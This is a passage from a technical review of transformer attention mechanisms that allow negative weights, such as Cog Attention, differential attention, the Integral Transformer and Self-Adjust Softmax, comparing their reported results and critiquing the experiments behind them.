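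Lv and colleagues tested this with pairs of nearly identical sequences. In one test, the first sequence was n + 1 ones, and the second was a zero followed by n ones. They measured the largest difference between corresponding entries of the two final vectors as n rose from 200 to 2,000. The difference shrank less in the Cog model, and a second test based on counting ones gave the same result. They divided each model's differences by its own value at n = 200, so the comparison shows how quickly the sequences become harder to tell apart, but not which model separates them better at a given length.

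Their theoretical explanation does not fit this test well. It starts from an upper bound on how much the final output can change when an early token changes. The bound multiplies factors along every route through the layers. Where a position passes information to itself, the factor is |α/β + 1|, where α is the attention weight, β comes from normalisation, and the 1 stands for the residual stream. If β is 1, a weight of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.2, and a weight of −0.2 gives 0.8. Negative weights can therefore reduce the bound. But a smaller upper bound limits the final vector's response to the first token more tightly, and in this test the Cog model responded more. Lv and colleagues suggest that the model uses negative weights selectively, to block irrelevant tokens and leave room for useful ones, but the bound does not show this.

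A separate comparison suggests that negative weights are not needed to reduce collapse. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) measured the rank of the attention matrices in small language models. A low rank means that many positions attend in nearly the same way. In the last layer, the rank was higher than in a standard transformer for 58 per cent of texts with Cog Attention, 59 per cent with differential attention, and 69 per cent with their own design, whose weights are all positive.

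### Softmax at both ends

When every layer used Cog Attention, Lv and colleagues found that the loss fell quickly at first, then more slowly than in a standard transformer. They attribute this to the signs being meaningless before training has shaped the query and key matrices. At that stage all scores are close to zero, so a softmax head computes a nearly uniform average, while a Cog head gives tokens weights of nearly equal size but arbitrary sign. If the signs over 2,048 tokens are independent, the weights typically sum to about 0.02 or −0.02, so the head nearly cancels whatever the tokens have in common.

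Keeping softmax in the first layer largely solved the problem. The table gives the training loss of the 141-million-parameter models:

| Layers that use softmax | Step 500 | Step 2,500 | Step 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.14 | 3.95 | 3.38 |
| None | 6.07 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| First | 6.14 | 3.99 | 3.39 |
| First and last | 6.15 | 4.02 | 3.38 |

When only the first layer used softmax, the weights in the last layer became almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative. A Cog row whose weights all have the same sign is a softmax row, possibly multiplied by −1. Training had therefore nearly returned the last layer to ordinary attention, and Lv and colleagues restored softmax there as well. They used softmax in more layers of their larger models: the first and last two layers of a 16-layer model with 600 million parameters, and the first and last three layers of a 22-layer model with 1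 billion. They trained the 16-layer model on 250 billion tokens and the 22-layer model on 50 billion.

### Language and image scores

After 100 billion tokens, the Cog model with 141 million parameters averaged 46.16 per cent on eight language tasks, compared with 45.24 for the standard transformer. The largest gain was on a two-way sentiment test, where Cog scored 54.59 per cent and the standard transformer 51.72, both close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On easier science questions, Cog scored 43.90 per cent and the standard transformer 42.34. The two models had nearly the same training loss over the first 50,000 steps, about 7 per cent of the run, so the better scores don't reflect faster early learning.

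Kobyzev and colleagues also found a gain of half a point or less when they trained Cog models with 125 million parameters. They saw no difference in how quickly or stably the models trained. The version with Cog Attention in every layer still scored slightly above the standard transformer, which suggests that softmax attention in the first and last layers helps but is not always essential.

Lv and colleagues also tested Cog Attention in diffusion models with 44 million parameters, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They again kept softmax in the first and last layers. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Cog Attention lowered FID from 3.39 to 3.27 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and from 5.99 to 5.85 on MS-COCO, where the model generates images from captions.

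Cog Attention also slightly improved image classification. In *DnA*, Campos, Maity and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image transformer with 86.6 million parameters, which classified 81.1 per cent of ImageNet test pictures correctly. Replacing its attention with either Cog or differential attention raised accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of negative weights, because Cog Attention also changes the row sum and how scores become weights. A better control would make all the weights positive but keep everything else in the formula.

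### The objection: the first token may be useful

Subtraction could also remove something the model needs. Kobyzev and colleagues accept that language models give too much attention to uninformative tokens such as punctuation and the start marker, but argue that a model should keep some of that attention. They cite studies in which models got worse when researchers dropped such tokens from the stored context, and others in which adding special tokens at the start improved performance.

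They then ran models with 125 million parameters on 1,600 texts from eight benchmarks and measured the share of heads that gave the start marker a negative weight at each position. The share averaged 50 per cent across layers with Cog Attention and 41 per cent with differential attention. They conclude that these designs aggressively eliminate attention to the marker.

A weight of −0.3 passes on as much of a token's value as a weight of 0.3, with the sign reversed, so a negative weight does not eliminate the token's contribution. Only a weight near zero does that. Even the sign means little in a Cog head, because flipping the signs of the query and value matrices together reverses every weight without changing the output. If training settled each head's overall sign by chance, about half the heads would give the marker a negative weight whether or not they used it. The 41 per cent for differential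 attention is harder to dismiss, because its second map is always subtracted when λ is positive.

The studies they cite also concern models trained with softmax. Ran-Milo proves that a softmax head needs the start marker in a task where it must output nothing until a trigger appears. The proof extends to other attention rules if the weights in every row sum to at least some positive constant and adding a token never increases an existing weight. Cog Attention doesn't meet the first condition, because its rows can sum to zero or less. Ran-Milo also trained models with the rule that sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one, and these models solved the task with almost no attention on the start marker. A token that a softmax model depends on may therefore be unnecessary in a model trained with another rule.

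But the first token can do more than absorb attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, as described earlier, setting its value to zero made predictions worse. Researchers could test the objection directly by setting only the negative weights on the start marker to zero in a trained Cog or differential model, or by training such a model with those weights restricted to positive values. Kobyzev and colleagues ran neither test.

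Campos and colleagues object more broadly that when two attention maps share values, subtracting one from the other also cancels useful tokens that both attend to. In their image classifier with differential attention, the outputs of the two maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so subtraction removed most of what each map contributed. Their alternative, DnA, gives the second map its own values and has it give the most weight to the tokens with the lowest scores. The similarity fell to 0.32, and accuracy on ImageNet rose to 81.9 per cent. This is stronger evidence for separate values than against negative weights, because a token no longer has a single signed weight when the two maps use different values.

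### Averaging the scores instead

The Integral Transformer keeps every weight positive. Kobyzev and colleagues treat attention scores as noisy measurements and average several of them before applying softmax:

softmax((1/S) Σₛ QₛKₛᵀ)

Here S is the number of sets of queries and keys, called signals, and each Kₛ includes the usual rescaling by the square root of its length. In the main experiments S is 8, and each query and key is an eighth of the usual length, so the number of parameters stays the same. The name refers to the averaging, which approximates an integral, whereas Differential Transformer takes a difference.

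Joining the eight short queries end to end gives one query of the usual length, and the same holds for the keys. The sum of the eight short inner products is therefore the inner product of the two long vectors, so after the rescaling, an Integral head computes the standard attention score divided by √8, or about 2.8. A standard head can produce the same scores by scaling down its query and key matrices, so averaging does not let the model represent anything new, apart from possible differences in how it encodes positions.

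The benefit must therefore come mainly from training. Smaller scores make attention more even at the start, which could help. The models' rotary position encodings could also matter, because they rotate parts of each query and key at different speeds, and shorter vectors allow fewer speeds. Testing an ordinary transformer with its scores divided by √8 would separate these explanations from the idea that averaging removes noise.

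Kobyzev and colleagues got an average benchmark result of 40.6 per cent when they averaged the scores before applying softmax, but only 35.5 per cent when they applied softmax to each signal first and averaged the resulting maps. They argue that averaging maps makes attention too flat.

### Head-to-head results

Kobyzev and colleagues trained all four designs from scratch and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They trained the models with 125 million parameters on 28 billion tokens and those with 1.2 billion on 128 billion. In their main versions, only the upper half of the layers used the new attention. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent:

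| Attention | 125M, upper half | 125M, all layers | 1.2B, upper half | 1.2B, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 39.8 | – | 47.2 |
| Cog | 40.3 | 40.1 | – | – |
| Differential | 40.5 | 40.3 | 47.6 | – |
| Integral, 8 signals | 41.2 | 40.6 | 48.9 | 48.2 |

The Integral Transformer had the highest average at both sizes, and its lead was larger in the bigger models. No Cog model with 1.2 billion parameters was trained. About a quarter of the Integral model's gain over softmax at that size came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The Integral model scored 26.9 per cent and the softmax model 23.1 per cent.

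Some of the lead at the smaller size may come from tuning. Kobyzev and colleagues tuned the number of signals and the share of layers on the 125-million-parameter models, but used the recommended settings for the two rival designs. With two signals, the Integral model scored 40.6, almost the same as the differential model. Its score also varied irregularly with the share of layers replaced, from 39.6 with the upper quarter to 40.6 with the upper half, 39.7 with the upper three quarters and 40.4 with all of them. Differences of half a point between designs could easily have causes unrelated to the start marker.

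The researchers also tested the models with 1.2 billion parameters on sixteen long-text tasks, with inputs up to four times as long as those in training. The Integral model scored highest on eleven. The differential model scored below the standard transformer on eleven, which fits the objection better than the short-test results do. But most scores were very low, and the researchers had extended the context without further training, so the scores also depend on how well each design works with that extension.

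The results show that a model with only positive weights can outperform signed ones, but not that negative weights on the first token did harm. Both signed designs scored slightly above softmax on the short tests, even though many of their heads gave that token a negative weight.

Kobyzev and colleagues also report that Cog and differential attention spread their weights most evenly over the tokens, followed by the Integral model and then softmax. Their measure is unreliable for signed weights because it subtracts the lowest weight from every weight in the row before rescaling the row to sum to one. This can make a highly concentrated row look nearly uniform. Suppose a row of 100 tokens has weights of −0.5 and 0.402 on two of them and 0.001 on each of the others. Those two tokens have 90 per cent of the absolute weight, but after subtraction and rescaling the first has a weight of zero and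 almost all the others have about 0.01 each.

### Multiplying softmax by the score

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adjust Softmax*, arrived at negative weights while trying to solve a different problem, very small gradients. If a token's softmax weight is A, that weight changes with the token's own score at a rate of A(1 − A), which goes to zero as A approaches 0 or 1. So when softmax gives a token almost all the attention, or almost none, the gradients shrink and the query and key matrices learn slowly.

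Their basic remedy is to multiply each softmax weight A by its score s. The new weight, sA, changes with s at the rate A + sA(1 − A), which approaches 1 instead of 0 as A approaches 1. It is negative whenever the score is negative. For the scores 2, 1 and −2, the new weights are 1.443, 0.265 and −0.026. Neither the new weights nor their absolute values have to sum to one.

The third token's negative weight is much smaller than under Cog Attention because softmax reduces it before the multiplication. A weight can be strongly negative only if its score is negative and still among the highest in its row. This method therefore allows subtraction but is poorly suited to adding one token while subtracting another with equal strength.

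Most of the experiments use a different version, which rescales the multiplier to lie between 0 and 1, so its weights are never negative. It turns the same three scores into weights of 0.721, 0.199 and 0. The improvements that Zheng and colleagues report for models with up to 2.7 billion parameters come from this version, so they are not evidence for negative weights.

They compared the two versions directly on a collection of books, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is better when lower. These are the results with rotary position encodings:

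| Sequence length | Softmax | Softmax times score | Non-negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 89.60 | 85.98 | 89.36 |
| 512 | 38.29 | 38.07 | 37.57 |
| 1,024 | 28.78 | 28.96 | 28.57 |

The version with negative weights was clearly best on short sequences, but the non-negative version did better on longer ones. With another position encoding, both versions beat softmax at every length. A transformer can therefore train successfully with some negative weights and row sums other than one, but it does not need them to beat softmax.

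*XCTFormer* (2026) tests the effect of the sign more directly, using a model for time series such as sensor readings. In this model, a learned table of positive and negative numbers sets the sign of each attention weight. About half the numbers are negative at the start, and their distribution changes little during training. The model performed about 1.3 per cent better than a version that set every negative weight to zero. But that version also lost roughly half of its connections, which may explain part of the difference. Making the negative weights positive instead would keep every connection and change only the sign.
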